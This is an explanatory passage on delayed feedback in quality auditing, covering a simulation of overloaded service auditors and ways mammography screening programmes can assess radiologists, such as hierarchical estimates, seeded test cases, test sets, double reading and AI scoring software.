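Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, simulated a firm that must choose the best of four versions of a service. The firm sends a fixed share of cases to human auditors, who take five times as long to check a failure as a success. The results below are for one auditor and the higher of two case arrival rates.

| Share of cases audited | Runs that identified a good version | Average audits still waiting at the end |
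|---|---|---|
| 40% | 165 of 200 | 821 |
| 70% | 16 of 200 | 6,976 |
| 100% | 0 of 200 | 13,005 |

One auditor could keep up with only about 35% of the cases, so ordering more audits lengthened the queue without producing usable results sooner. Adding a second auditor raised the number of successful runs with full auditing from 0 to 169. The firm uses results only in the order it submitted the cases, so one unfinished audit holds up all later ones for the same version. It does this because successes come back faster, and counting results as they arrived would make every version look better than it is.

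In an earlier version of the paper, Ao and colleagues showed that late audits postpone a decision by at most the longest audit delay. This bound is reassuring only if delays have a limit, and in an overloaded queue the wait keeps growing. A panel reviewing interval cancers can have the same problem if it accepts more cases than its radiologists have time to read.

An overloaded auditor may also skip cases. In a simulation of language models allocating scarce resources, *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?* (2026) found that an overloaded auditor reviewed 65.6% of cases instead of all of them, but its judgment of those cases was no worse. Reviewing the riskiest cases first recovered most of the lost coverage. However, Deng's method requires a random sample, and cases picked for their risk are not one. Ao and colleagues let the chance of an audit vary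 between cases but keep it above zero for all of them, and they give more weight to audited cases that were less likely to be chosen.

### Partial remedies

A programme can get more out of small counts by analysing all its reviewers together in a hierarchical model. The model estimates how much reviewers differ from one another and pulls each reviewer's own figure towards the average, more strongly if she has little data. Suppose radiologists average 3 misses a year, and their true rates typically differ from this by about 1. A common version of the model then estimates a reader's rate as

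(9 + her misses) / (3 + her years of data)

which amounts to giving everyone three extra years of average results. A reader with 6 misses in her first year gets an estimate of 3.75, not 6. If she has 24 after four years, it rises to 4.7. This protects readers who had a bad year, but it also makes a truly poor reader look better than she is for a long time. It doesn't shorten the wait, and it treats a radiologist who receives the hardest cases as if her work were like everyone else's.

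Seeded test cases avoid the wait for late outcomes. The programme mixes old mammograms with known outcomes into a radiologist's worklist and checks her answers at once. If 100 of these a year show visible cancers, the gap between a reader who finds 80 and one who finds 60 is larger than chance would usually produce. But a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year normally sees about 25 cancers. With 100 more she would see five times as many, and might become more suspicious than usual.

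Separate test sets have a similar problem, because radiologists know that they are taking a test. *Radiologist Self-training* studied Australian test sets that show readers their scores and the true site of each cancer when they finish. Radiologists from outside the national programme correctly cleared 79% of healthy cases when they took the test at their clinics and 73% at workshops. Different people may have chosen each setting, which could explain the difference, but either way a test score is an uncertain guide to daily work.

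Second readings also give quick feedback. If two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and only one wants to recall a woman who proves to have cancer, the other learns of the miss within weeks. This can happen often. Larsen and colleagues looked at 58 screen-detected cancers that moved up to the top score under the new software. In 23 of them, one of the two original readers had cleared the woman. The 58 cancers were probably harder to detect than most.

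A second reading cannot reveal an error that both readers make. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, two radiologists independently read each of 99,013 mammograms. The programme found 704 cancers, and another 162 came to light within two years. MASAI's procedure removes much of the feedback from a second reader, because a single radiologist reads about nine in ten mammograms. Most of that radiologist's misses will be discovered only as interval cancers or at the next screen.

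Larsen and colleagues showed that rerunning old cases through new software gives results on mature outcomes within days, but this tests only the software. To test readers as well, programmes could seed the current worklist with old mammograms that have known outcomes and have been marked by the new version. This would test today's readers with today's software, though on images from older machines, and the type of machine can matter. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the software gave a woman with cancer a higher score than a woman without it 93% of the time on images from Siemens machines and 90% of the time on images from GE machines.
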